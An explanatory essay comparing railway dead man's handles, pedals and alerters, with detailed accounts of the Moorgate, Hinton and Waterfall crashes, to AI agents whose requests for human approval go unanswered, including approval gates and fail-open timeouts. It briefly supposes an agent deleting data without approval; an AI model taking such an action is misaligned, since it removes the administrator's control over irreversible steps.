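# Dead man's switches and railway vigilance controls as precedents for AI agents whose requests go unanswered

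## Trains, AI agents and a person who does not respond

A dead man's switch is a device that acts when the person in charge of a machine stops responding. Railways have used these devices for more than a century, beginning with spring-loaded handles on electric trains, to stop a train whose driver has collapsed or fallen asleep. Developers of AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps and limited supervision, now face a problem that looks similar. An agent sometimes reaches a step that needs a person's permission when nobody is there to give it.

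If a driver alone in the cab of a commuter train loses consciousness between stations at 50 miles per hour, the motors keep pulling and the passengers notice nothing. The next signal may be red, so the train must be able to stop without him and before anyone else knows that something is wrong.

Suppose a company has set an AI agent to free up space on its servers overnight. At two in the morning, the agent finds several hundred gigabytes of old database copies that no program has opened for a year. Its instructions forbid it to delete data without approval from the administrator responsible, so it sends her a message, but she is asleep and doesn't see it. The copies may be useless, or they may be the only record of something the company will want later. Meanwhile, the disks continue to fill. Until she wakes, the agent can wait, delete the copies without approval, or ask one of her colleagues.

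In both cases, a machine is running and the person responsible for it does not respond. Railway controls stop the train. Whether an AI agent should also stop depends on what the silence means in each case and what would be lost by stopping.

### How far a train runs before it stops

A train cannot steer around an obstacle, and it takes a long way to stop. The distance depends heavily on the kind of train. Aboukhalil (2006), in an MIT master's thesis titled *Systems Approach to the Design of Locomotive Fatigue Management Technologies*, gives a figure that looks wrong: a commuter train needs about two miles to stop from roughly 50 mph on flat track, and more if bad weather or fallen leaves have made the rails slippery.

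A real emergency stop took less than a tenth of that. In February 2015 an eight-car Metro-North commuter train approached a level crossing in Valhalla, New York, at 59 mph, with a car on the track. According to *Highway-Railroad Grade Crossing Collision*, a summary by the US accident investigation board (NTSB), the train's driver applied the emergency brakes about 260 feet before the crossing, and the train stopped about 665 feet beyond the point of collision. The stop therefore took about 925 feet. The collision may have shortened it, but probably not by much, because the train had slowed to 51 mph when it hit the car, and braking at that rate all the way would have stopped it in a little over 1,000 feet.

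Steel wheels grip steel rails poorly, so even a short train stops more slowly than a car. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers article *Sanding system slashes braking distance from 1,200m to less than 400m* gives a design braking rate of up to 1.3 metres per second squared for UK trains, against up to 10 for a car. Timetables are based on a rate of only 0.6. From 50 mph, a train stops in about a quarter of a mile (1,370 feet) at 0.6 and in about 630 feet at 1.3. A train that takes two miles to stop from the same speed is braking at about 0.08.

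Rails can get nearly that slippery. Moisture, iron oxide, oil or leaves can cut the coefficient of friction between wheel and rail to 0.01, and a train needs about 0.14 to 0.2 to brake as the timetable assumes. At 0.01, a train braking from 50 mph would take a little over a mile and a half to stop. So the thesis figure would suit a commuter train on very dirty rails, or a heavy freight train, better than a commuter train on an ordinary day.

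*Track Safety Basics*, from the US rail safety organisation Operation Lifesaver, says the average freight train travelling at 55 mph takes more than a mile to stop. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, gives a mile or more for a freight train in *Stop. Trains Can't*, but about 600 feet for a light rail train. Freight trains need this distance partly because of their weight, and partly because conventional air brakes apply car by car as the change in air pressure travels back along a train that may itself be more than a mile long.

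The brakes account for only part of the run after a driver's last action. If a device brakes the train after a period of silence, that period has to pass first, and the whole distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the time before the brakes come on and $a$ the braking rate. At 50 mph a train covers 73 feet every second. Suppose the device has a 30-second timer. The train then runs 2,200 feet before it begins to slow, which is more than the 1,370 feet it needs to stop at the timetable rate. This is why the timing of such devices is a safety question in its own right. The US rule for passenger trains, in a copy on the legal site Chan Robles, leaves the timing to each railroad but obliges it to take account of maximum train speed and the capabilities of the signal system, and to document its reasons.

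When a train driver stops responding, nobody else may be in a position to act. Steam locomotives also carried a fireman, who could almost always stop the train, but on a modern urban line the driver typically sits alone in a closed cab. Aboukhalil explains that because of a train's mass, the driver must adjust throttle and brake well before a signal or landmark comes into view, working from a memorised picture of the route. A driver who dozes through that moment may wake in time to see a red signal but too late to stop before it.

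A driver may also stop responding because they have fallen asleep. Most US passenger train drivers know their schedules months ahead, but many freight drivers work on a first-in, first-out rota. Their shifts can start at any hour, and they have trouble predicting even the next day's start time.

### Holding a handle and answering an alarm

A dead man's control is a handle, pedal or switch that the driver must hold, and that stops the machine when he lets go. It reacts to the loss of physical contact, so it can act almost at once. But a slumped body or a heavy object can also supply that contact. People defeat a safety device, both by accident and on purpose, when they make it register a responsive person when there is none.

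A vigilance device asks the driver for an action at intervals and brakes the train if none comes. The driver's press, release or control movement is the acknowledgement. In North America the usual name for such a device on a locomotive is an alerter, and ordinary control movements usually reset it too, so that a driver who is busy with the throttle need not also press a button. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Railroad Locomotive Safety Standards* (2015) define the alerter by a sequence of steps:

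1. The device monitors selected controls that the driver operates.
2. If none of them changes within a set time, it starts audible and visual alarms that grow more pressing.
3. If the driver neither moves a monitored control nor presses a reset, a penalty brake application stops the train.

A copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked for updates in February 2026 has the same definition. A penalty brake is an automatic brake application that the driver cannot cancel until the train has stopped, even if they wake up partway through.

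The passenger-train rule distinguishes between the two kinds of device. It requires a penalty brake if the driver fails either to respond to the alerter or to maintain proper contact with the "deadman control". A driver can satisfy one requirement without the other, because a sleeping driver's foot may stay on a pedal for miles, while an alerter would have sounded in that time.

Both devices are fail-safe, meaning that a failure leads to the less dangerous state, which for a train is usually standing still with the brakes on. Designers can apply the same principle to faults in the device itself, so that a vigilance device cuts the power and brakes the train if its own electricity supply fails.

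### Kill switches, watchdog timers and fail-deadly devices

Three other mechanisms resemble a dead man's control closely enough that people mix up the names.

A kill switch, or emergency stop, is a control for shutting a machine down in a hurry. Someone has to notice the danger and then act, and engineers make the button large and obvious so that a panicking operator or a bystander can use it. It is no help to a train whose only driver is unconscious. People understandably confuse it with a dead man's switch, since both stop a machine and some devices do both jobs. The lever on a lawnmower handle stops the blades if the user falls, and many users also let go of it to switch the engine off. A button that shuts down an AI agent is a kill switch, and it does nothing in the case of the database copies because the person who would press it is asleep.

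A watchdog timer is a counter that a working program resets at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the counter runs out and the timer restarts the computer or switches to a backup. It works in nearly the same way as an alerter, but it monitors a program instead of a train driver. Many spacecraft carry a version that any valid command from the ground resets. When it runs out, the spacecraft tries other settings, such as a backup receiver, because its designers took a lack of commands to mean that the equipment had failed and the controllers were still on duty.

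The assumption comes from the designer, because a timer cannot tell the two kinds of silence apart. The agent has the same difficulty. The administrator may be asleep, or the message may never have reached her because the company's mail server is down. Contacting a colleague helps in the first case, but in the second the message to the colleague may be lost too.

In a fail-deadly device, silence triggers the harmful act. The simplest example is a bomb that goes off when the person holding its switch lets go. The US Strategic Air Command used the same idea in its nuclear bombers. Once the crew had armed the system, it would detonate the weapons on board if the aircraft dropped below a set altitude, as it would after being shot down. These devices work like a dead man's control, except that the release triggers a different action. Software versions delete or publish a person's files if he fails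 to log in for, say, a week, and whether they count as safe or deadly depends on one's point of view.

### A request for a decision

An escalation is a request from an agent to a person for a decision or permission that the agent does not have. An approval gate is a point at which software holds the agent's action until a person approves it. The two often occur together, but a gate does not depend on the agent following its instructions. In the example above, the agent escalated because its instructions forbade it to delete without approval, and an agent that misread or lost track of those instructions could have gone ahead. With an approval gate, the storage system itself would have refused the delete command until the administrator approved, even if the agent had misread its instructions.

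The timeout is how long a request can wait before it counts as unanswered, and the fallback is what the system does then. A system fails closed if it blocks the action when no answer comes, and fails open if it lets the action go ahead. An approval gate with no timeout holds the action indefinitely, so it in effect fails closed, though nobody chose that. A gate that fails open on a deletion works like a fail-deadly device, although its designer presumably meant only to keep work moving.

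Most of these terms have a counterpart on the railway. The alerter's interval is a timeout and the penalty brake is a fallback. The replies differ, however. Any press of the button resets the alerter, because the press only has to show that someone at the controls can still move. The administrator has to make a judgement about the database copies, and to do so she may need to find out what is in them, who made them and whether another copy exists. If she types "yes" ten seconds after the message wakes her, the agent has its permission, but the company has learned little about whether the copies matter.

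The person's role is also different. On a train, the device checks on the driver, whereas an AI agent does the work itself and a person checks on it. If the driver doesn't respond, the train is moving with nobody driving it, which is an emergency at any hour. It is normal for an administrator not to respond at two in the morning. The agent then lacks permission for one action, but the rest of its work that night may be in order.

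For a train, an engineer can calculate from the speed, the braking rate and the distance to the next hazard how long a device can safely wait. No such formula exists for the deletion, where the safe timeout depends on whether the disks will last until the administrator wakes, probably at seven.

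## The spring-loaded handle on electric trains

In January 1903 the *Indianapolis Journal* reported that a steam train in Tennessee had run perhaps eight miles with its driver dead at the throttle. The driver, named Young, had apparently been hit on the head by a rock that fell from the side of a cutting. The fireman, Matlock, noticed nothing until the train ran through the next station without stopping. He then crossed the cab, found Young dead and stopped the train.

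Electric trains had no fire to tend, so when railways began to electrify at the end of the nineteenth century, they no longer needed a fireman and the driver worked alone in the cab, as How It Works' *What is the dead man's handle?* explains. Many railways still kept two people on electric and diesel locomotives for decades. On city lines, however, the second employee was usually a guard or conductor who rode further back, worked the doors and could not see the track ahead.

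### From the button to the brakes

*Electric Railways* (Cravath and Trow, 1907), an American textbook, describes an early version in the control system that General Electric built for trains with motors under several cars. The motorman's controller handled only a small current, which ran the length of the train to magnets under each car. Each magnet pulled together two heavy copper contacts, which let the main current through to the motors. The motorman had to hold down a push button on the handle for as long as the power was on. When he released it, the small circuit opened, the magnets switched off and the contacts on every car fell open. A break in the control wire would have had the same effect. According to the textbook, the name refers to the possibility that the motorman might "fall dead or in a faint at his post".

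Cravath and Trow mention only the loss of current, but a train without current coasts, and it may coast a long way downhill. When engineers planned new trains for a London tube line in the 1970s, they calculated that a train running down a 1 in 150 slope with its power off would not go much above 30 mph. That reassured them about speeding, but it also means that cutting the power there would not have stopped a train.

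Other versions therefore applied the brakes as well. *How It Works* describes a flat knob on top of the controller handle, which a 1912 poster called *The Ghostly Driver* publicised. The knob's spring was weak enough for the driver to hold the knob down without effort, and if he lifted his hand, the current went off and the brakes came on. An undated newspaper item, *Show Engine Safety Device*, describes a handle that the driver could not move from its off position without pressing a button, and that flew back to off when he let go. By 1931 the device was ordinary enough for a New Zealand newspaper to explain it in four sentences (Star (Christchurch), 1931).

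The fullest description of such a handle comes from an accident inquiry. Lieutenant Colonel I. K. A. McNaughton, a British railway inspector, examined one on a London tube train built to a 1938 design, for the Department of the Environment's *Report on the Accident that occurred on 28th February 1975 at Moorgate* (1976). The driver worked the brake with his left hand and the power with his right. The power handle also moved up and down, and this vertical movement was the dead man's control:

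1. The driver pressed the end of the handle down through about 10 degrees, which took a force of 15 pounds, and moved a separate key from "Off" to forward or reverse. This armed the device.
2. He kept the handle down for as long as the train ran. Holding it took less force than pressing it down had.
3. If the handle came up, the train made an emergency brake application at once, and a set of contacts cut the power to the motors.

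The driver could switch the control off only by turning both the handle and the key to "Off". Once the train had built up speed, though, he could move the handle from the far left back to the middle, where it was easier to hold down, and the train would stay on full power. Motorman Lang, who drove on the line, told the inquiry that he sometimes did this.

### Subways and one-man streetcars

New York City Transit told Newman (2010), a *New York Times* reporter, that every subway train in the city's history had carried the device. *NYC train safety 1951* (Here in Van Nuys, 2008), a blog post, quotes a 1951 article that lists the "dead-man's button" alongside devices that stopped a train if two cars came apart or if it passed a red signal. The button protected only against the motorman's hand coming off the handle.

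Popular accounts credit New York's worst subway crash with spreading the dead man's handle further, though the motorman was fully conscious. On 1 November 1918, during a strike, the Brooklyn Rapid Transit Company had a crew dispatcher, Edward Luciano, drive a rush-hour train carrying about 650 people. He had received two hours of instruction and worked one shift, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Malbone Street Wreck of 1918* (2018). He took a curve with a 6 mph limit at 30 mph or more, and two light wooden cars hit the walls of the tunnel under Malbone Street. At least 93 people died. Luciano was unhurt. The company's examination found that the brakes worked and that he had not used the emergency setting.

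A dead man's handle could have stopped that train only if Luciano had let go of it. Still, the wreck created pressure for automatic protection of all kinds. Katherine Reeves of the New York Transit Museum told Smithsonian Magazine that it sped up the installation of train stops, arms beside the track that trip the brakes of a train passing a red signal. It also led to third-rail covers and stricter training. Her list does not include dead man's controls, so the wreck plausibly helped spread them, but this is poorly documented. That role need not conflict with New York City Transit's claim, because the Malbone Street train belonged to an older elevated line, whose cars may have lacked equipment that the subway's had.

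Streetcar companies had a more direct reason to want the device: it let them run a car with one employee instead of two. The Birney One-Man Safety Car, a small mass-produced model of the 1910s, was the first to bring it into wide use. But dead man's equipment stayed fairly rare on American streetcars until the PCC car, a standard design of the 1930s. Its driver controlled power and brakes with the right foot and held down a dead man's pedal with the left. Main-line locomotives also used pedals, and crews found ways to defeat them by keeping them pressed down.

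### Three trains that stopped in New York

On the morning of 28 April 2010, Domenick Occhiogrosso, a 50-year-old train operator with 23 years in the cab, pulled a crowded G train out of Long Island City–Court Square station in Queens. The next station was barely a quarter of a mile away, but the train stopped before its last car had left the platform. The conductor walked to the front and found him unconscious, and a hospital pronounced him dead at 9:20, apparently of a heart attack. Newman reported this the same day, and *Dead man's switch deployed on G train* (Kabak, 2010) gives a matching account.

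This case is well sourced, since Newman gave the time, the place and the driver's name, and cited transit officials. He did not report any technical examination of the train, so it is an inference that the released handle caused the stop. The inference is strong because nothing else in either account would explain why the train stopped there with its driver unconscious.

Several officials and subway experts told Newman that they had never heard of an earlier case. A Manhattan borough historian then identified two, in 1927 and 1940. Both are much weaker evidence than the G train case because they rely on the historian's word.

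The surviving record probably understates how often the handle has stopped a train. A safe stop gives nobody much reason to hold an inquiry, whereas a fatal crash may produce a long official report.

### Why a driver might not let go

The designers assumed that an incapacitated driver would let go of the handle. This happens in most faints and many heart attacks because the muscles go slack, but it also depends on how the driver is sitting and how strong the spring is.

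A stiff spring is safer because the driver must make an effort to hold the handle down, but doing so all day tires him and tempts him to find a way round the device. A weak spring is less tiring, but the weight of a limp hand may be enough to keep the handle down. Newman gives the force on a New York handle as "several pounds", and a man's whole arm weighs roughly eight pounds, so an unconscious operator could in principle hold the handle down if his arm came to rest on it.

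A driver who falls ill can also make a mistake before he collapses. At Edgware in London in 1946, a driver had a heart attack as his train entered the terminus. He seems to have disabled the dead man's control by turning the key to "Off" too early, possibly because he thought the train had already stopped. The train ran through the platform at about 15 mph and hit the buffers at 5 to 7 mph. Eight passengers suffered minor injuries or shock, and the driver died before rescuers could free him.

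The handle also cannot help drivers who are conscious and holding it but have lost track of where they are, because it responds only to the hand's grip. In 1971 a driver who apparently thought he was on the main line took an empty train into the end wall of a siding at Tooting Broadway at about 30 mph and died.

### Moorgate, 1975

At 8:46 a.m. on 28 February 1975, a six-car tube train entered Moorgate station, the end of its line in the City of London, at between 30 and 40 mph. It ran the length of the platform, went through a heap of sand meant to stop slow overruns, and hit the wall at the end of a short tunnel. The crash killed 42 passengers and the driver, Leslie Newson.

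Newson was 56 and known for his caution. Colleagues said he usually shut off power early, coasted, and entered the platform at about 10 mph or less. McNaughton found no sign that Newson did anything in the 36 seconds between moving the power handle to the middle position and the crash.

There is unusually good evidence that Newson was holding the handle. Each motor car had a rotating switch, called a camshaft, that ran back to its off position whenever the power was cut, which took 2.3 seconds in tests. The collision had jammed the front car's camshaft partway, so the power had gone off less than two seconds before the impact. McNaughton attributed the power cut to the sand heap, which tripped the train's emergency brake. If Newson had released the handle earlier, the power would have gone off earlier.

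Four people who saw Newson from the platform as he passed gave similar accounts of a man sitting upright and facing forward, and one, a Mr Board, thought he looked paralysed or frozen in position. McNaughton went back to the platform and found that the light was good enough to make out a driver's posture but not the expression in his eyes. X-rays supported the witnesses' accounts. The fractures suggested that Newson's left hand had gripped something rigid and that the heel of his right hand had rested on something like a large round knob. He had not raised his hands to protect his face.

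McNaughton found no fault in the brakes or the dead man's mechanism, and the investigators found no skid marks on the track. Newson had only to lift his right hand to stop the train. The red lamp at the end of the platform came into view about 600 feet ahead. At 36 mph and the peak emergency braking rate for a tube train, 4.4 feet per second squared, the train would have needed about 320 feet to stop, and somewhat more in practice because the braking force takes time to build up.

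The approach had no other automatic protection. The signal into an empty terminal platform was routinely green, a sign set a 15 mph limit over the points, and there was no train stop at the end of the platform. The guard, Harris, was 18 and in the last car. He had left his post to look for a newspaper and was reading the advertisements when he saw the station lights. McNaughton called him idle but concluded that his idleness made no difference. Even an attentive guard would have noticed nothing wrong until the last car reached the points, and by then the front of the train was halfway along the platform. Matlock, the Tennessee fireman, was in the cab and had miles in which to act.

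McNaughton's conclusion that Newson was conscious until the collision is less secure than his findings about the machinery. He reasoned that the handle would have stopped the train if Newson had collapsed, fallen asleep or lost consciousness. Part of that argument assumes that an unconscious man would let go of the handle. The witnesses and the X-rays provide independent evidence that Newson's muscles were working, but this doesn't establish that he was aware of anything.

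At the inquest, London Transport's chief medical officer, Dr Raffle, described a rare condition that could explain the crash, akinesis with mutism. In this condition, a tiny clot in the midbrain can freeze a person without slackening his muscles, so he stays upright and keeps pressing the handle. Doctors could have confirmed it only by examining the driver's brain under a microscope, but after four days in the wreckage the brain was in no condition for that. McNaughton accepted that this was possible but had no evidence for it, and he said much the same of suicide. The jury returned a verdict of accidental death. The National Archives' *Moorgate tube crash* and Londonist's fifty-year retrospective, *The Moorgate Tube Crash*, both describe the cause as still unexplained.

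McNaughton's recommendation did not depend on the answer. He proposed a control that would check the train's speed and stop it should a driver become incapacitated and "for some reason continue to hold down the deadman's ...", which his own reasoning had ruled out in Newson's case. He recommended this rather than a better handle or a vigilance device. He accepted that only full automation could stop a driver who meant to crash, but he thought the risk too small to justify the cost at every terminus.

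At Moorgate, the engineers planned three extra train stops on each approach, with timing sections ahead of them. The first would brake any train that had not slowed to 15 mph by the points, even if the driver was still holding the handle.

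## Locomotive pedals and how they were held down

At Moorgate, the driver's muscles probably kept the handle down. Freight locomotives had a foot pedal for the same purpose, and on many of them something other than the driver held it down.

### How the pedal worked

The pedal sat on the floor in front of the driver's seat and operated a valve in the locomotive's compressed-air system. Whenever the locomotive's own brakes were off, the driver had to keep the pedal pressed to the floor with his foot. On Canadian National (CN), one of Canada's two main freight railways, this is what happened if he let it rise:

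1. A whistle sounded in the cab.
2. If the driver pressed the pedal down again within six seconds, the train ran on as before.
3. If he did not, the device cut the engines to idle and made a penalty brake application at full service strength, which is the hardest braking short of an emergency stop.

The London tube handle braked the train at once. The pedal's six-second pause suited freight work, where a driver moves about in his seat over a long shift and stopping a heavy train suddenly carries its own risks. The pause added little to the stopping distance, since a train at 50 mph covers about 440 feet in six seconds and a freight train needs a mile or more to stop anyway.

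Holding the pedal down for hours was tiring because the driver had to keep the same leg muscles tense and could not rest them without setting off the whistle. Many drivers instead weighed the pedal down with a brick or a worn-out brake shoe, the block that presses on a wheel to slow it. Foisy (1986), in *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision*, found that crews did this routinely, and that employees, unions, managers and the federal regulator had long known about it.

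The Canadian government had appointed Foisy, an Alberta judge, to investigate a collision. His commission accepted that discomfort was part of the reason drivers blocked the pedal, but some kept it blocked for a whole trip, longer than they needed to rest a leg. They did not block it when a supervisor rode with them, so they evidently knew they were breaking a rule.

The pedal could also be disconnected with a valve, which was protected only by a seal. In 1985 the regulator's staff inspected the pedals on 5,341 locomotives and found 750 of them, or 14 per cent, out of action. In 524 cases the seal was missing or broken. The count probably misses most of the pedals held down with bricks, because a driver could remove the brick before the inspector reached the cab.

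### Hinton, 1986

On the morning of 8 February 1986, a CN freight train passed a red signal and collided with a passenger train about 11 miles east of Hinton, Alberta. The collision killed 23 people and injured 71.

The freight train had three locomotives and 114 loaded cars, weighed about 12,800 tons and was more than a mile long. Jack Hudson was driving, with trainman Mark Edwards in the cab beside him. The conductor, Wayne Smith, rode in the caboose, the crew car at the back of the train. The route west from the town of Edson begins with a long climb. According to Foisy, the climb took about an hour and forty minutes at full throttle and roughly 20 mph, in a hot and noisy cab where the crew had almost nothing to do but look at track they had seen many times.

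After the summit the line ran downhill to Dalehurst, where two tracks became one. The dispatcher had set the points there for the passenger train to leave the single track, so the freight train had to wait. A signal about two and a half miles before Dalehurst required Hudson to slow to 30 mph and be ready to stop at the next signal, which was red.

Hudson's train did not slow. CN's engineers simulated the journey on a computer with the throttle fully open and no braking, and the simulated times matched the recorded ones to within seconds. A similar freight train that they ran over the same route in April gave nearly the same result. The commission concluded that Hudson's train had exceeded the 50 mph limit for the last five miles and had hit the passenger train at about 59 mph. It had therefore run for more than five minutes with no sign that anyone was controlling it, including about three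 minutes after the first signal. The two trains were in sight of each other for some 19 seconds, and neither braked.

The pedal was the only device on Hudson's locomotive for checking on him. The locomotive lacked what CN called a reset safety control, a vigilance device that reset whenever the driver used one of six controls or pressed a button. If the driver did neither for 20 to 127 seconds, depending on the train's speed, the device gave a warning for about 23 seconds and then braked the train.

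The second locomotive in the same train had one, but the crew was driving from the first. CN had put that locomotive in front because it had a "comfort cab", a newer type with better crew conditions, and CN had agreed with the drivers' union to lead with those whenever it could. CN began fitting the new device in 1978 and by 1985 had fitted it to 459 of about 1,800 locomotives. It had no policy of fitting locomotives with comfort cabs first, even though it tried to lead with them.

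The device would probably have stopped the train if Hudson was asleep or unconscious. Even at its longest setting, it would have braked after two and a half minutes without a response. CN's engineers calculated that emergency braking would have kept the freight train off the single track if it had begun by a point about two miles past the first signal. If Hudson had stopped responding when the speeding began, the device would have braked well over a minute before the train reached that point, though somewhat less forcefully than emergency braking. Foisy writes in his overview that the collision would "in all likelihood" not have happened with the device in the lead locomotive. The detailed chapters call this a strong possibility, which fits the evidence better because drowsy drivers can sometimes still press a button, and nobody knows whether Hudson could have.

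### What the commission could not establish

None of the three men had slept enough. Hudson had slept at most three and a half hours in the bunkhouse at Edson, Edwards less than five and Smith about four. Before the outward trip, Edwards had told Smith that he was not feeling well and could use a good sleep.

Hudson's shifts over the previous month had started at all hours, and Dr Alison Smiley, an ergonomics expert who advised the commission, concluded that he would have been chronically tired. His hours were not unusual for CN. Smiley found that another CN driver, on freight trains, had worked more than 21 hours, taken three hours off and then worked nearly 21 more.

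Crews had a right to book rest before the return journey but rarely used it. They preferred to sleep at home, and if a trainman or the conductor booked rest, the others (except the driver) had to stay too.

Hudson also had uncontrolled diabetes, untreated high blood pressure and a history of alcoholism. Tests found no alcohol or drugs in his body or in Edwards's. Foisy had no direct evidence of a heart attack or stroke in Hudson, but could not rule one out. Edwards had no pedal to hold but could have applied the emergency brake at any time, and fatigue is the most likely explanation for why he didn't.

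The commission could not determine whether Hudson had blocked his pedal, but called it a reasonable possibility. Colleagues who had ridden with him did not know his habits, and the wreckage did not settle the question. The evidence was circumstantial. Blocking was common, the train ran for miles with nobody in control, and the brakes never came on. But the pedal acted only if the driver's foot came off it, so the brakes would also have stayed off if he had fallen asleep with his foot on an unblocked pedal.

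### The conductor's radio call

CN also relied on the conductor to act if the driver did not respond. As the train neared certain signals, the conductor had to radio the crew at the front, who had to tell him what the signal showed. If nobody answered, he had to stop the train. In June 1985 CN added the words "when practicable" to both halves of this rule without explaining the change to its crews. Managers later insisted that the new wording had altered nothing, but few of the conductors who testified were sure what the rule now required.

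Smith told the commission that he had called repeatedly on two radios and heard nothing. He said he did not pull the emergency brake because he thought Hudson had the train under control and was already braking. The simulations ruled out any such braking, and the commission did not rely on that part of his account. He also said he was trying the second radio when the caboose passed the first signal. The locomotive was by then more than a mile ahead, but he still had most of a minute in which an emergency stop would have prevented the collision.

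Many other crew members said they would have done the same. Some thought a sudden stop might derail the train. Others seemed more worried about angering the driver and having to explain the stop to the dispatcher. The rule had a clear fallback, but the conductor could always find a harmless reason for the silence, and he would have to answer for a needless stop. The commission recommended deleting "when practicable" and leaving the conductor no discretion.

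### What the managers knew

Douglas Fletcher, CN's senior vice-president of operations, told the commission that he had known for years about problems with the pedal. CN had reduced the force needed to hold it down, tried stricter supervision, and worked with a manufacturer on an early alerter in the 1960s. The commission did not believe that the former railway workers employed by the regulator could have been unaware of the practice. By the end of June 1986, the regulator had still not raised its inspection results with the railways' operating officers.

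Crews also broke other rules. A federal official reviewed evidence from the people who had worked five or six trains in the area that morning and found 19 possible violations, most of them in full view of other employees. Hudson's crew had taken over their train at Edson while it was moving, skipping the usual checks. The senior manager there said he knew nothing of the practice, but the commission did not accept that management was unaware of it. CN checked speeds by radar but did not hide the equipment, and a manager would sometimes radio the driver about the check. A CN vice-president said that secret checks made people resentful.

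Foisy described a "railroader culture" in which an employee gained standing by working long hours and by not reporting a colleague's mistakes or illness. Hudson had 50 demerit points in 1984, and 60 meant dismissal. When a radar check caught him later that year at 19 mph in a 10 mph zone, he received a letter but no points.

The commission made these recommendations about safety devices:

- CN and the passenger operator, VIA Rail, should have reset safety controls in place by January 1988, CN in all its lead locomotives and VIA in its whole fleet. Until then, CN should put locomotives with the device in front, whatever their cabs were like.
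- The regulator should stop accepting the pedal as a way to comply with the law.
- The authorities should prosecute employees who disabled a safety device, and railways that tolerated it. The railways should also dismiss the employees.
- By the end of 1989, main lines with centrally controlled signals should have equipment that stopped a train whatever its crew did.

Replacing the pedal was probably more effective than threatening punishment. CN had already tried firm supervision without success, and drivers have much less reason to defeat a device that they reset by driving.

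### Waterfall, 2003

Seventeen years later, a train near Sydney crashed with its pedal apparently held down only by the driver's legs. At about 7:14 a.m. on 31 January 2003, a four-car Tangara electric train overturned on a curve two kilometres south of Waterfall station. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* reconstructed the journey from signal records, because nobody had switched on the train's two data loggers.

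The train left Waterfall normally. Once it had cleared the station, the driver moved the power handle to its highest setting, which was probably his last action. About 68 seconds later, the train passed the last signal before the curve, still under full power. The speed limit on the curve was 60 km/h, and the train was travelling at about 117 km/h.

A Tangara driver had two dead man's controls and needed to hold only one of them. One was a twist grip on the power handle, and the other was a pedal that he had to keep in a middle position. If he pressed the pedal too hard or too lightly, the train lost power and the emergency brakes came on. The middle position should have made the pedal harder to defeat, because a heavy object could press it too far.

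However, like the London handle, the pedal took less force to hold than to set. On the trains that investigators measured, setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons, about the weight of nine kilograms. Once set, it did not release until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, or four to five and a half kilograms. The railway's specification gave a minimum force for setting the pedal, but none for releasing it.

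### The driver and the weight of his legs

The driver was 53 and weighed about 118 kg. The post-mortem found that one of his main heart arteries was up to 90 per cent blocked. The pathologist agreed at the public inquiry that he would have attributed the death to the man's heart if the man had collapsed in the street. There was very little blood around the body, which suggests that the driver's circulation had stopped before the impact.

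People usually describe this as a heart attack or cardiac arrest at the controls. The NSW Ministry of Transport makes the slightly weaker claim that there was a high probability that a medical condition had incapacitated him. The investigators also thought that he might have had a microsleep, a lapse of attention that usually lasts from two to 30 seconds. He had just come back from five weeks' leave to shifts that began at 1:12 a.m., and he had overslept on the first day. The lack of blood favours a heart attack or cardiac arrest, and a microsleep of 68 seconds would have been unusually long.

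To find out why the pedal had not acted, the investigators asked three police officers of the driver's height and weight to sit in a train simulator and go limp. The weight of a man's legs alone could hold the pedal in position if both feet were on it. The pedal could also stay in position with one foot on it if his legs were crossed, or if a foot or knee was wedged against the cab fittings. The twist grip could stay in position too, but not reliably. The investigators repeated some of the tests in a real train, with similar results.

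The tests used only three volunteers and cannot show how this driver was actually sitting. But they do show that an unconscious man of his build could have kept the train running without being in an unusual posture.

### The guard at the back

The guard was the railway's other safeguard if a driver collapsed. According to a training workbook, guards had to be ready to stop the train immediately in an emergency, and the guard had an emergency brake valve in his cab. He told the inquiry that he had not used it, and an examination of the valve confirmed this. Many passengers had noticed that the train was going much faster than usual.

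The guard's training did not cover the situation well, and nobody had told guards to monitor the driver's health or alertness, or the train's speed. Speeding was also common on that stretch, where 37 per cent of trains in the week up to the accident had average speeds they could reach only by exceeding the limits. Some drivers and guards disliked each other, which may have made guards reluctant to interfere. According to the railway's own fatigue model, the guard was more than twice as tired as someone at the end of an average working week. His lawyers argued that he had probably had a microsleep, but he denied being asleep.

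### Warnings from 1988

An instructor at the State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, had found the fault in the pedal the year the Tangara entered service. In November 1988 he warned the project manager that the weight of his legs kept the pedal set while the train was under power if his feet were well forward on it. He said he could also keep it set by jamming his feet under the heater above the pedal.

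The railway and the manufacturer, Goninan, corresponded about this for more than two years. In December 1990 Goninan replied that it could not reproduce the problem. In March 1991 it conceded that a driver could in theory hold the pedal with the weight of his legs, but only if he weighed more than 115 kg. Goninan seems to have meant this as reassurance, but many train drivers weigh that much.

Over the next 12 years the file on the pedal grew to include risk assessments, complaints about strain injuries, and studies on adding a vigilance device. Investigators could find only one change, to the direction in which the handle twisted, which the railway made for the drivers' comfort and health. In May 2001 a doctor working for the railway recorded the driver's weight as 116 kg and passed him fit. The railway therefore had both the limit and the driver's weight on record, but it had no hazard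 register in which anyone would have compared them.

A few days after the accident, another driver reported that he could override the pedal by wedging his foot under the heater. In its documents about his report, the railway treated this method as newly discovered.

The investigators found that the railway's medical standards also relied on the pedal, assuming that it would always stop the train if a driver collapsed. The standards did not require tests to predict a heart attack, and the doctor who examined the driver in 2001 was assessing his condition on that day.

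Goninan's lawyers replied that nobody could design a foot pedal without limitations, and that the railway's specification had not asked for one. Both points have some merit, but they support adding another device, an option the railway had been studying for years.

### By choice and by accident

Nobody proved that there was a weight on Hudson's pedal at Hinton, so it isn't certain that the pedal was defeated on purpose. At Waterfall, the driver may have held his pedal down by accident, but the investigators found signs that drivers had been cheating the Tangara's pedal for years. Some drivers knew of colleagues who wedged the stick of a red signal flag between the desk and the pedal. The rear cab of the crashed train had marks that fitted a flagstick, as did all 29 other cars that the investigators checked. In eight of them, someone had stuck a gum-like substance under the desk, apparently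 to stop the stick from slipping. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, and none of this shows that the driver had wedged his own pedal that morning.

Deliberate and accidental defeat of the pedal call for different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. A driver who holds the pedal down with a brick usually does so because his leg aches, and a lighter pedal might persuade him to stop. CN lightened its pedal for roughly this reason. But a limp leg can hold down a light pedal, just as a limp hand can hold a handle with a weak spring, and punishment can't prevent this because the driver is unconscious. The driver with the brick also knows that his safety device is off, whereas the Waterfall driver, as far as anyone can tell, thought his was working.

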